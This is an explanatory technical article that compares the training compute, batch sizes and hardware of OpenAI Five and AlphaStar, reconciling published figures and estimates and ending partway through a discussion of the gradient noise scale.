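# Compute, batch size and sample counts behind OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

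## The two projects and how their training worked

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play competitive video games at or near the level of the best human players. OpenAI, an American AI company, trained OpenAI Five on Dota 2 from June 2018 to April 2019. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained AlphaStar on StarCraft II and published the finished system in autumn 2019. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The two training runs were among the largest of their kind at the time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) is the OpenAI team's account of its own work, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent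 reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) is the AlphaStar team's.

### The games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character who collects gold, buys items and fights. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The game engine runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so one decision point, or timestep, covers 0.133 seconds, and a full game has about 20,000 timesteps. Chess games usually last about 80 moves and Go games about 150. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, and good players have to infer the rest. Berner and colleagues counted the actions available to each hero in two games against professionals and found averages of 8,000 to 80,000 per timestep, depending on the hero.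 A chess player has around 35 legal moves and a Go player around 250.

Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), starts with a small base and a few workers, and builds an economy and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. AlphaStar's games took roughly ten minutes, though *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of an early version, gives an upper limit of about an hour. Players can see enemy units only when their own units are within sight of them, so they send out scouts. No single strategy is best because, as in rock-paper-scissors, each one loses to some other strategy. Vinyals and colleagues report about 10^26 possible choices at each step.

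Most of the gap between 80,000 and 10^26 comes from what a player controls. A Dota 2 player controls one hero, whereas a StarCraft II player can give a command to any subset of their units, and 50 units have 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15. Many of these choices have the same effect in practice, so 10^26 is a poor measure of how much harder StarCraft II is. The two games also advance at different rates. AlphaStar chose when to observe the game again, on average after 370 milliseconds, while the StarCraft II engine advances every 45 milliseconds, so one agent step spans about eight game steps. A count of "steps" therefore means little unless one knows whether they are agent steps or game steps.

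### The networks

An agent's policy is a function that takes everything the agent has observed so far and gives a probability for each available action. The program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In both projects the policy was a neural network, and training meant adjusting the network's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output.

The final version of OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters. 84% of them were in a 4,096-unit LSTM, a type of layer that carries a memory from one timestep to the next. Five copies of the network played the five heroes. AlphaStar's network had 139 million weights, but only 55 million were needed at inference, when the trained agent plays. The value functions, which estimate how well the game will go from a given situation, were among the parts needed only for training.

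Both networks took structured data from the game, such as the position and health of each visible unit, rather than the pixels on a screen. This was partly to save computation. According to Berner and colleagues, drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied OpenAI Five's computation many times over.

### One cycle of training

The cycle begins with ordinary processors (CPUs) that run the games. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. The CPUs ran only the game engine and, at each timestep, sent the heroes' observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs ran the network on about 60 observations at a time and sent back actions. A rollout is a stretch of play that a current or past agent generates in this way for use as training data.

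The agent played these games against itself, which is called self-play. OpenAI Five's latest policy played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. AlphaStar's opponents came from a league of agents, all of which had started out by imitating human games.

Since a game of Dota 2 lasts so long, OpenAI's machines did not wait for the end. After every 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds of play, they sent what they had to an experience buffer, a store in the memory of a separate pool of GPUs, the optimizers. Each optimizer drew experience at random from its buffer and computed a gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and relative size of the change that would most increase reward. Stripped of refinements, the gradient in this family of methods is

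g = (1/B) · Σ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ. Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted. The update makes the action more likely in similar situations if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. B is the batch size, the amount of experience in the average. With nine other heroes on the map and thousands of timesteps between a decision and the final result, a single piece of experience is weak evidence that an action was good, so averaging over many pieces makes the direction of the update more reliable.

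The optimizers then averaged their gradients across the whole pool and all made the same small change to the parameters, which completed one gradient step. OpenAI Five used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that limits how far an update can move the policy. After every 32 gradient steps, the optimizers published the new parameters to a central store. The GPUs that chose the actions fetched them, and play continued with the updated policy. It took one to two minutes to get from new parameters to the experience they produced.

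AlphaStar's training used the same loop on different hardware. For each agent, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once on CPUs with about 4,200 cores in total, or nearly four matches per core. Sixteen devices with TPUs, Google's own AI accelerators, computed the actions. A separate TPU learner with 128 cores stored the incoming experience in a buffer and went through it twice to update the parameters. The hardware playing the matches fetched the updated parameters every ten seconds. DeepMind ran twelve of these setups in parallel, one for each agent in training.

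The projects also rewarded different things. AlphaStar received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the match, with extra rewards in some games for following a human player's strategy. OpenAI Five received points for winning and, throughout the game, for gold, damage to enemy buildings and many other things that experienced players consider useful. These intermediate rewards shorten the delay between an action and feedback on it.

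Both systems used one set of accelerators for playing and another for learning. A compute figure may cover only the accelerators used for learning, as OpenAI Five's does, or both sets.

### What the agents achieved

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It had lost both its exhibition games against professional line-ups in August 2018 at The International, the game's annual world championship. OpenAI Five won all twelve games in Berner and colleagues' list of major matches from October 2018 onwards, including the two against OG.

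Two games are a small sample, and a team facing an opponent for the first time has little chance to find its weak points. OpenAI therefore opened the agent to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, some before play had properly begun, but the win rate without those games is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat the agent, for 42 losses in all, so at least one team won more than once.

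OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at a time. Hand-written rules, not the network, determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases.

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. That version played only one race on one map. It could also observe every visible part of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera. MaNa later won a game against a prototype that had to use the camera.

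The final system used a camera-like view and was limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. DeepMind entered it anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, where it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. That server had about 90,000 ranked players, so the published percentiles imply that roughly 60 people ranked above the Protoss agent and 200 above the Zerg agent. The three agents won 61 of their 90 final games. This win rate is not comparable to OpenAI Five's 99.4%, because Battle.net matches players of similar strength, while OpenAI let anyone play. Anonymity also kept opponents from studying AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well the agent would hold up under repeated play.

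OpenAI Five beat the best team in the world at a restricted version of Dota 2, while AlphaStar came close to the best individual players at the full game of StarCraft II. The two projects therefore used their compute to achieve different things.

### TrueSkill and Elo

Matches against strong humans are too rare to track an agent's progress from day to day, so both teams had their agents play against other programs and converted the results into ratings. A given difference between two players' ratings corresponds to the same win rate anywhere on the scale.

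OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system from Microsoft Research. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0. A scripted program that could defeat beginners but not amateurs had about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG had 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. About eighteen such gaps separate the scripted program from the version that beat OG. During training, OpenAI based each new rating on 750 games against reference agents of similar strength, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The reference agents all played under the latest rules, which put those from earlier versions of the game at a disadvantage, so part of the measured rise reflects the change of rules.

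DeepMind used Elo ratings, familiar from chess, but with a different formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/400))

The formula for chess ratings uses 10 where AlphaStar's uses e. A 400-point lead therefore means a win rate of 91% in chess but only 73% in AlphaStar's league, so anyone who reads AlphaStar's Elo curves as if they were chess ratings will overestimate the gains. Battle.net ratings use another scale, MMR (Match Making Rating), which the game's publisher, Blizzard, maintains for human players. The Elo and MMR gaps in the table follow from the formulas that Vinyals and colleagues give.

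| Scale | Zero point | Gap for an 80% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSkill (OpenAI Five) | An agent that acts at random | About 8.3 |
| Elo (AlphaStar's league) | The game's built-in "elite" bot; in some experiments, a bot that never acts | About 555 |
| MMR (Battle.net) | Blizzard's own scale | About 480 |

Each of these ratings measures a player's skill relative to a particular pool of opponents in a particular game, so a rise in TrueSkill has no equivalent in Elo.

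### The three quantities and the claim

Compute, batch size and experience describe what the two runs consumed. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, usually given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Batch size is the amount of play used for each gradient step, measured in either timesteps or longer sequences. Experience is the total amount of play the agents generated, measured in timesteps, games or years.

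Berner and colleagues attribute OpenAI Five's success to scale, saying that they used existing methods with larger batches and longer training. They also hypothesize that such methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel. People often draw a broader conclusion from the two projects, that skill in reinforcement learning rises predictably with compute and needs no new algorithms. Either part of this could be true without the other. Existing methods might be enough even if nobody could predict how much compute a given level of play would take, and skill might rise smoothly with compute only because a new method had made that possible. Vinyals and colleagues, however, describe AlphaStar as combining new and existing techniques.

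## Training compute: what the published figures count

OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take 50, by the day it beat OG. Vinyals and colleagues report AlphaStar's hardware and training time but not the number of operations. Under a common assumption about hardware utilization, AlphaStar's training used about 2,300 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI's figure covers only optimization compute, the operations spent on computing gradients and updating the network. The AlphaStar estimate of 2,300 also covers the accelerators that chose actions during the games, and the assumption behind it could be wrong by a factor of two or more. The two figures therefore do not show that AlphaStar used three times as much compute.

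A petaflop/s-day is an amount of computation, not a speed, and Wikipedia compares it to the kilowatt-hour. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, which halves the total. OpenAI counted the pair as two, as does Our World in Data in its database of training compute.

### OpenAI's totals

OpenAI released compute figures for its Dota 2 agents at several points. The two rows marked "about" are estimates based on OpenAI's remarks about the training run, so they are rougher than the rest.

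| Agent and date | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one bot, 2017 | 8 | 6.9 × 10^20 |
| Five-player model, 6 June 2018 | 11 (originally 40) | 9.5 × 10^20 |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 35 (originally 190) | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| OpenAI Five at The International, 22 August 2018 | about 100 | 8.6 × 10^21 |
| OpenAI Five, mid-December 2018 | about 600 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI Five against OG, 13 April 2019 | 770 ± 50 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
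| OpenAI Five at shutdown, 22 April 2019 | 820 ± 50 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
| Rerun, May to July 2019 | 150 ± 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Rerun, in the last row, is a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match against OG, using the final versions of the game and the network.

OpenAI (2018) published the first three figures in a post the day after a public match in August 2018, in which OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team that included four former or current professionals. The post now lists 11 petaflop/s-days for the June model and 35 for the August model, but it originally listed 40 and 190. OpenAI replaced the original numbers on 14 April 2019, the day after the match against OG, saying only that it had done a more rigorous analysis. The original numbers are still in circulation because the pseudonymous writer gwern quoted them in *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a Reddit thread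 from the time.

OpenAI overestimated the compute of its models by factors of 3.6 and 5.4. Its later totals have error margins of 5 to 10%, much smaller than those errors. The correction note applies only to the June and August models, so the figure of 8 petaflop/s-days for the one-on-one bot may still come from the older, less careful method.

After the match against OG, OpenAI (2019) gave a rounded total of 800 petaflop/s-days and attributed the agent's improvement since The International to "8x more training compute". That implies about 100 petaflop/s-days at The International. This contradicts the original figure of 190 for 5 August, two and a half weeks earlier, because a run's total compute cannot fall.

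The corrected figure of 35 petaflop/s-days removes the contradiction, but to reach 100, OpenAI Five would still have needed 3.8 petaflop/s-days per day for 17 days, after averaging 0.6 per day since early June. OpenAI did not enlarge the network until 26 August, so the whole increase would have had to come from faster or larger gradient steps. The factor of eight is probably only approximate.

Compute also accumulated unevenly over the following months. Berner and colleagues describe a bend in the agent's skill curve at around 600 petaflop/s-days and connect it with a new action and a game update, which they date to 14 and 20 December 2018. By then, training had used nearly 80% of the compute behind the win over OG, with almost four months still to go.

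### How OpenAI counted the operations

Berner and colleagues divided the training run into segments and started a new one at each major change to the agent or the batch size. They then added up the segments:

C = Σ 32 × (i_end − i_start) × G × c

Here i_start and i_end are the iteration numbers at the beginning and end of a segment. Each iteration consists of 32 gradient steps. G is the number of optimizer GPUs, and c is the number of operations each GPU performs per gradient step. The team calculated c using a tool that adds up the operations in a computation. The tool is part of TensorFlow, the software library that ran the network.

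This method counts the operations that the training calculation requires, regardless of how fast the GPUs were or how long they sat idle. It comes from an earlier study of trends in training compute, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which counted operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, the study multiplied the hardware's top speed by the training time and by an assumed utilization (the fraction of its top speed that the hardware reached), usually 33% for GPUs. Our World in Data also prefers counted operations, because estimating from hardware requires assuming a utilization.

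OpenAI's count is approximate. TensorFlow's total includes operations for logging and for catching numerical errors, as well as side predictions, such as the agent's estimate of its chance of winning, that neither play nor training needed. It leaves out computation on the optimizer machines' CPUs. Berner and colleagues put these ambiguities at around 5%. For OpenAI Five they also used a simplified history that skipped some crashes and restarts, which they thought added at most another 5% error. They call the combined margin "very crude". The ±5 on Rerun's 150 is only about 3%, which is tighter than their 5% estimate for the ambiguities would justify.

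### What the OpenAI figures leave out

The optimizer GPUs account for only part of what OpenAI spent on machines.

| Machines | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Share of cost | In the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer GPUs | 480 to 1,536 | 512 | about 30% | Yes |
| GPUs that chose the actions | 500 to 1,440 | 512 | about 30% | No |
| CPUs that ran the games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 | about 30% | No |
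| Controllers, skill testing and other overhead | | | about 10% | No |

The machine counts for OpenAI Five changed as the project grew. OpenAI's first post about the agent, in June 2018, mentioned 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores. Six months into the project, the number of GPUs was several times higher.

The optimizers account for about 30% of the cost, which is not the same as 30% of the operations, so dividing 770 petaflop/s-days by 0.3 to get about 2,600 does not give the true total. To choose an action, the network does a forward pass, which computes its output from its input. To learn from the same timestep, it does another forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the result and takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Learning from a timestep therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as playing it.

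Rerun used each piece of experience about once, so its acting GPUs must have performed roughly a third as many operations as its optimizers. That adds about 50 petaflop/s-days to the published 150. The same ratio adds about 260 to OpenAI Five's 770, for a total of around 1,030. The OpenAI Five estimate is rougher because the average number of times it used each piece of experience varied from 0.8 to 2.7 during training.

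OpenAI still needed about as many GPUs for acting as for learning, probably because GPUs do more arithmetic per second on large batches than on small ones. An acting GPU handled about 60 observations at a time, while an optimizer worked through 1,920 timesteps in every gradient step. The game CPUs did a different kind of calculation, for which petaflop/s-days are a poor measure.

The totals also exclude side experiments and failed attempts. Berner and colleagues tested the effects of batch size and data quality in runs of about a week, with a standard setup one-eighth the size of Rerun's. At one-eighth of Rerun's average daily compute, one such run would have used about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Researchers usually leave such experiments out of compute figures because the final run is much easier to count, and OpenAI did the same to make its figures comparable with theirs.

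### Why surgery blurs the total

The start of the final training run is clear in most projects, but not in OpenAI Five, because OpenAI used surgery, its term for carrying a trained network over to a changed architecture or a new version of the game. On 26 August 2018, for example, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. It gave the new parameters random values small enough that the enlarged network would play about as well as the old one, then resumed training. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries during the agent's training.

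The published figure includes the roughly 600 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI had spent by December 2018, because OpenAI chose surgery over starting again from scratch. Had it restarted then, the usual convention would have treated that compute as part of an earlier experiment, and the figure would have covered only the new run. Berner and colleagues make the same point about a hypothetical restart after five months and advise readers to take the OpenAI Five figure "with a large grain of salt".

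Surgery also makes the run's start date unclear. According to OpenAI's August 2018 post, the parameters of that month's agent had been in training since 9 June, through six major revisions. Berner and colleagues date the start of the run to 30 June. The three-week difference adds little compute, since the agent was using less than one petaflop/s-day per day at the time. The published total also excludes training that OpenAI discarded. OpenAI abandoned many unsuccessful surgeries, and because of restarts and reversals, the run's 180 days of training took ten calendar months.

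Rerun avoids these problems because it had one network and one version of the game throughout. It also ended up stronger than OpenAI Five on about a fifth of the compute, but it benefited from what the team had learned during the longer run, including a simpler schedule of training settings. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days are therefore the compute needed to train such an agent once OpenAI knew how. The 770 petaflop/s-days used for OpenAI Five, the agent that beat OG, include training with rules and network designs that OpenAI later changed.

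### Checking the totals against the size of the network

Berner and colleagues published enough details of Rerun for an outsider to estimate its compute in another way. If a network uses each of its parameters once per observation, it needs about six operations per parameter to learn from that observation: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and twice as many in the backward pass. Rerun lasted for about 56,000 iterations, with 983,040 timesteps in each gradient step, and its network had 158.5 million parameters. Five copies of the network, one for each hero, processed every timestep. Multiplying all of this together gives

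56,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 5 × 6 × 158.5 million ≈ 8.4 × 10^21 operations

or about 97 petaflop/s-days, against the reported 150.

The estimate includes a factor of five because each timestep covers all five heroes. Berner and colleagues describe the timesteps in their batches as "each with five hero policy replicas". Reading a timestep as the view of a single hero would remove the factor and lower the estimate to 19 petaflop/s-days, which is almost eight times too low.

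The remaining gap between 97 and 150 petaflop/s-days comes largely from the assumption that the network uses each parameter only once per hero and timestep. That is true of the LSTM, which has 84% of the parameters and accounts for about 81 of the 97. Most of the other parameters process the observations, and the network applies many of them repeatedly. It runs the same weights on each of up to 189 units, and also reuses weights across the heroes' abilities and items. The total would reach 150 if the network used these other parameters four or five times on average, which is quite plausible with so many units on the map.

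The same method gives a rougher check on OpenAI Five itself. Its network had about 44 million parameters for the first 91,000 iterations and about 157 million for the next 129,000, which takes the run to early April 2019. The resulting estimate is 264 petaflop/s-days with the smallest batch size OpenAI used and 845 with the largest. If this estimate is too low by the same proportion as it was for Rerun, the reported 770 petaflop/s-days corresponds to an average batch of just under two million timesteps. This is consistent with the typical size of approximately two million that Berner and colleagues report.

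The check also supports the corrected figure for August 2018. By 17 August the run had reached iteration 81,821. At the smallest batch size, this implies about 39 petaflop/s-days, close to the corrected 35 for 5 August. Even at the largest batch size, which OpenAI could hardly have reached by then, the simple estimate is about 125. Accounting for repeated use of parameters could raise that to 190, but only if the run was already at its peak size.

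### AlphaStar's hardware

AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league. Vinyals and colleagues report that each of the twelve agents trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days in the league stage.

AlphaStar's published figure of 32 TPUs per agent counts devices with four chips and eight cores each. "TPU" can also mean a single chip or one of a chip's two cores, and the choice changes the total by up to a factor of eight. The paper's description of the training system shows that the figure counts devices. Each agent used 16 eight-core devices to choose actions and another 128 cores for the learner, which makes 256 cores, or 32 devices. Thirty-two chips would have only 64 cores, a quarter of the right total and fewer than the learner alone used.

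The league as a whole used 384 devices with 3,072 cores, half for acting and half for learning. Its matches ran on about 50,000 CPU cores. Rerun used 51,200 CPUs, so the two runs used a similar amount of hardware to play games, although the two teams may have counted CPUs differently.

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* also interprets the hardware as 384 units of eight cores. It calculates that 44 days would have cost an outside customer $3.24 million at Google's public price of $8 per unit per hour. Since DeepMind and Google belong to the same company, this is not what DeepMind paid. The figure excludes the CPUs.

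The AlphaStar league produced almost 900 players, but only twelve agents were learning at any one time. Nearly all of the players were frozen copies of those twelve, saved at intervals so that others could train against them. Counting 32 TPUs for 44 days for each of the 900 players would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 75.

The 44 days do not include the imitation stage, in which AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games. This omission probably matters little, because one pass through the recordings comes to a few billion decisions, at a few thousand per game, while the learners processed about 2.3 trillion during the league. The imitation stage would account for a large share of the compute only if DeepMind had repeated the recordings hundreds of times. As with OpenAI Five, the total also excludes side experiments and earlier versions, including the one that played TLO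 and MaNa.

### From hardware to operations

An eight-core TPU device of this generation has a top speed of 420 teraflop/s, or 4.2 × 10^14 operations per second. No hardware keeps up its top speed throughout a training run, so the conversion needs a utilization. With the 33% that OpenAI usually assumed for GPUs, the calculation is

12 × 32 × 420 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 operations

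The last number is the seconds in a day. The result is about 2,300 petaflop/s-days, of which the learners account for about 1,170.

Some evidence supports the 33%. In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI estimated the compute used by several systems both by counting operations and from the hardware. The two estimates were 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 22 and 31 for a much larger search for new network designs. The study gives both estimates for five systems, and they differ by a factor of at most 1.4. But all five ran on GPUs, and none learned by playing a game. OpenAI also warned that the hardware method can easily be off by a factor of two.

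The assumption that every device ran at 33% of its top speed is weakest for the devices that chose the actions. AlphaStar's learners used each piece of experience twice, and each use takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass, so a learner performed about six times as much arithmetic on a step of the game as it took to choose the action. Even if the acting devices also chose every action for the opponent, they would have performed about a third as many operations as the learners, on the same hardware. If the learners ran at 33% of their top speed, the acting devices must have run at 11% or less, and the total is between 1,400 and 1,600 petaflop/s-days instead of 2,300.

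The estimate based on the number of parameters gives a very different answer. Each learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second and AlphaStar's network had 139 million weights, so the twelve learners together come to

12 × 50,000 × 44 × 86,400 × 6 × 139 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

or 22 petaflop/s-days. For Rerun, the same method fell short by a factor of 1.5. Here it is lower than the hardware estimate for the learners by a factor of 53.

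AlphaStar's design could account for a gap of this size. Its network takes in a list of up to 512 units and other objects, and a map of 128 by 128 squares. It applies the same weights to every object on the list and, in another part of the network, to positions across the map, where a single weight may be used thousands of times in one step. If one-tenth of the weights were used once for each of 512 objects and the rest were used only once, the average weight would be used 52 times, which would close the gap almost exactly. The one-tenth share is hypothetical and illustrates how few of the weights would need to be reused this way. The simple estimate works much better for OpenAI Five because most of its parameters are in the LSTM.

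The 22 petaflop/s-days are therefore a loose lower bound. The learners could have done at most about 3,550 petaflop/s-days, which would have required running at top speed for all 44 days.

For comparison, Rerun's optimizers performed 150 petaflop/s-days of compute in 55 days on 512 GPUs, an average of about 5.3 teraflop/s per GPU. (Berner and colleagues give both 12 June and 12 July 2019 as Rerun's end date, but only July fits a two-month run.) At 33% utilization, each of AlphaStar's TPU chips would have averaged about 35 teraflop/s, more than six times as much. A chip designed for this kind of arithmetic could reach that rate, but if the TPU chips averaged only as much as Rerun's GPUs, the learners' total would drop to 180 petaflop/s-days.

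### Whether the two can be ranked

A fair comparison has to cover the same work on both sides. The table uses the calculations above wherever there is no published figure.

| | OpenAI Five, to the OG match | Rerun | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 | about 1,170 at 33% utilization; at least 22 |
| Learning and acting | about 1,030 | about 200 | about 1,400 to 1,600, or 2,300 if the acting devices also reached 33% |
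| Basis for the learning figure | Counted operations | Counted operations | Hardware and time |

AlphaStar's central estimate for learning alone, in petaflop/s-days, is about one and a half times OpenAI Five's. The two would be equal if AlphaStar's learners had averaged 22% of their top speed instead of 33%. An error of that size is well within what OpenAI considered normal for the hardware method, so we cannot tell from the published numbers which system used more compute. AlphaStar is more likely to have used more than Rerun, because its learners would have needed to average only a little over 4% of their top speed to match it.

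Berner and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar and OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube had "matched or slightly exceeded" the scale of OpenAI Five. They used "scale" to mean batch size, network size and training time together. They gave no compute figure for AlphaStar.

The ranking also depends on what counts as one system. OpenAI trained a single network that played all its heroes, whereas DeepMind's league trained twelve networks to produce three that played on Battle.net, one for each race. Dividing the learners' central estimate equally among the twelve gives just under 100 petaflop/s-days per agent, an eighth of OpenAI Five's total. The three main agents learned by playing against the other nine as well as each other, so DeepMind could not have produced the same agents by running only three of the twelve setups. The league's total is therefore the right figure for the compute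 behind the whole result.

The detailed network description that Vinyals and colleagues published alongside their paper would allow a better estimate for AlphaStar. Someone could count the operations in a single agent step and multiply by the 50,000 steps that each learner processed per second, without having to assume a utilization for the learners.

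## Batch size: how large it grew and what that bought

Each gradient step in OpenAI Five's training averaged over one to three million timesteps of play. Berner and colleagues believe that training on very large batches was new to reinforcement learning when the project began. A larger batch makes the direction of each update more reliable but takes more play and more machines, so it saves money only if training needs proportionally fewer steps. In OpenAI's test, early in training, a batch eight times larger cut the number of steps by a factor of about 2.5.

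### Counting OpenAI Five's batch

OpenAI grouped 16 consecutive timesteps (64 game frames, or about two seconds of play) into a sample. The network processed the timesteps of a sample in order, so that its memory layer could learn from short sequences of events. Each optimizer GPU took about 120 samples at a time, the most that would fit in its memory, and the optimizers averaged their gradients. The total batch was therefore

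B = number of optimizer GPUs × samples per GPU × 16 timesteps

For Rerun this gives 512 × 120 × 16 = 983,040 timesteps, or 36 hours of play at normal speed. The published figures for OpenAI Five's peak differ slightly. The paper's main text gives 1,536 GPUs with 120 samples each, while its table of training settings lists up to 128 samples per GPU.

| Training run | Optimizer GPUs | Samples per GPU | Batch in samples | Batch in timesteps |
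|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of OpenAI's batch-size test | 64 | 120 | 7,680 | 122,880 |
| Rerun | 512 | 120 | 61,440 | 983,040 |
| OpenAI Five, smallest batch | 480 | 128 | 61,440 | 983,040 |
| OpenAI Five, peak (main text) | 1,536 | 120 | 184,320 | 2,949,120 |
| OpenAI Five, peak (settings table) | 1,536 | 128 | 196,608 | 3,145,728 |

The two peaks differ by less than 7%, but confusing the units causes much larger errors. A batch of 61,440 samples contains 983,040 timesteps, or 3.9 million game frames. The batches of about two million "frames" every two seconds in the paper's abstract must be measured in timesteps, because two million game frames would be only 500,000 timesteps, half the smallest batch in the table. The pace in the abstract also fits the rest of the paper, since some 220,000 iterations of 32 gradient steps in 180 days of training come to one step every 2.2 seconds.

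The first public version of the agent already trained on batches of over a million timesteps, according to *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), written with OpenAI's Dota team. OpenAI was using 256 GPUs in June 2018, so each GPU must have handled at least 3,900 timesteps, twice as many as in Rerun. The network was much smaller then, with a memory layer of 1,024 units instead of 4,096, which probably left more room for gameplay data in each GPU's memory. Between June 2018 and the peak, the number of GPUs grew sixfold but the batch only about threefold.

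OpenAI filled each GPU with as many samples as it could hold, so these batch sizes depended on the number of GPUs rather than on a calculation of which size would train the agent best. Berner and colleagues say that the batch size changed many times as more or less hardware became available.

### AlphaStar's batch

DeepMind measured AlphaStar's batch size in sequences, or stretches of consecutive play from one match. Each of a learner's 128 TPU cores processed four sequences at a time, for a batch of 512 sequences. The number of agent steps in that batch depends on the sequence length, which Vinyals and colleagues don't give in their description of the training system.

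The length of a match sets a rough upper limit on AlphaStar's batch size. At one decision every 370 milliseconds, a ten-minute match has about 1,600 agent steps. Even if every sequence had been a whole match, the batch would have held about 830,000 agent steps, fewer than the smallest batch OpenAI Five used. If each sequence had 16 steps, like OpenAI's samples, the batch would have held only 8,192. A learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second, so it would have made one update every 17 seconds with whole matches and about six per second with 16-step sequences.

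AlphaStar's batches therefore probably contained fewer decisions than OpenAI Five's, but they may have covered as much playing time or more, since an AlphaStar step lasts nearly three times as long as an OpenAI Five timestep. A batch of 512 whole matches would cover 85 hours of play, compared with 36 hours for Rerun and 109 hours for OpenAI Five's peak of 2,949,120 timesteps.

Each of the league's twelve learners updated a different network, so none of them benefited from averaging over the others' play. Adding up their batches to get 6,144 sequences would therefore be wrong.

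### Why averaging helps

Averaging the gradient over a batch partly cancels its noise, because the noise differs from one timestep to the next while the useful part is common to them. If the timesteps are independent, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times larger has an error about 2.8 times smaller.

Timesteps in a Dota 2 batch are partly correlated. The 16 in a sample come from the same two seconds of one game, and the five heroes on a team have nearly identical observations. Averaging over a million of these timesteps therefore reduces gradient noise less than averaging over a million independent ones would.

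Both projects also reduced gradient noise without enlarging the batch. OpenAI used a setting called team spirit to determine how much of each hero's reward came from its own successes and how much from the team's average. It gradually raised the setting from 0.3 to 1, at which point all five heroes shared every reward equally. Berner and colleagues found that a low value early in training reduced gradient variance because it gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions. DeepMind let AlphaStar's value function see the opponent's observations during training, also to reduce variance. Halving the variance of the gradient from a single timestep reduces noise in the batch average as much as doubling the batch does, without requiring extra play.

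### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish and colleagues wanted to predict how large a batch can usefully be. At the time, researchers mostly found out by trial and error, and the sizes that worked ranged from thousands of images for image recognition to more than a million timesteps for Dota 2. Their answer compares the noise in the gradient with the gradient itself:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, which an infinitely large batch would give, and |G|² is its squared length. Σ describes how gradients from single examples vary around G, and tr(Σ) is the sum of their variances over all the network's parameters. The simple noise scale is the ratio tr(Σ)/|G|². It has the same unit as the batch size, so the two can be compared directly.

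When the batch size equals the noise scale, the average squared error of the gradient estimate equals the squared length of the true gradient. A much smaller batch gives an update that is mostly noise. When the batch is 100 times larger than the noise scale, the typical error is a tenth of the gradient's length, and doubling the batch again hardly changes the direction of the update.

To connect this ratio to the speed of training, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by a quadratic curve around the current parameters. They then asked how far the best possible step would reduce it on average, given a noisy gradient. The answer is

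ΔL(B) = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

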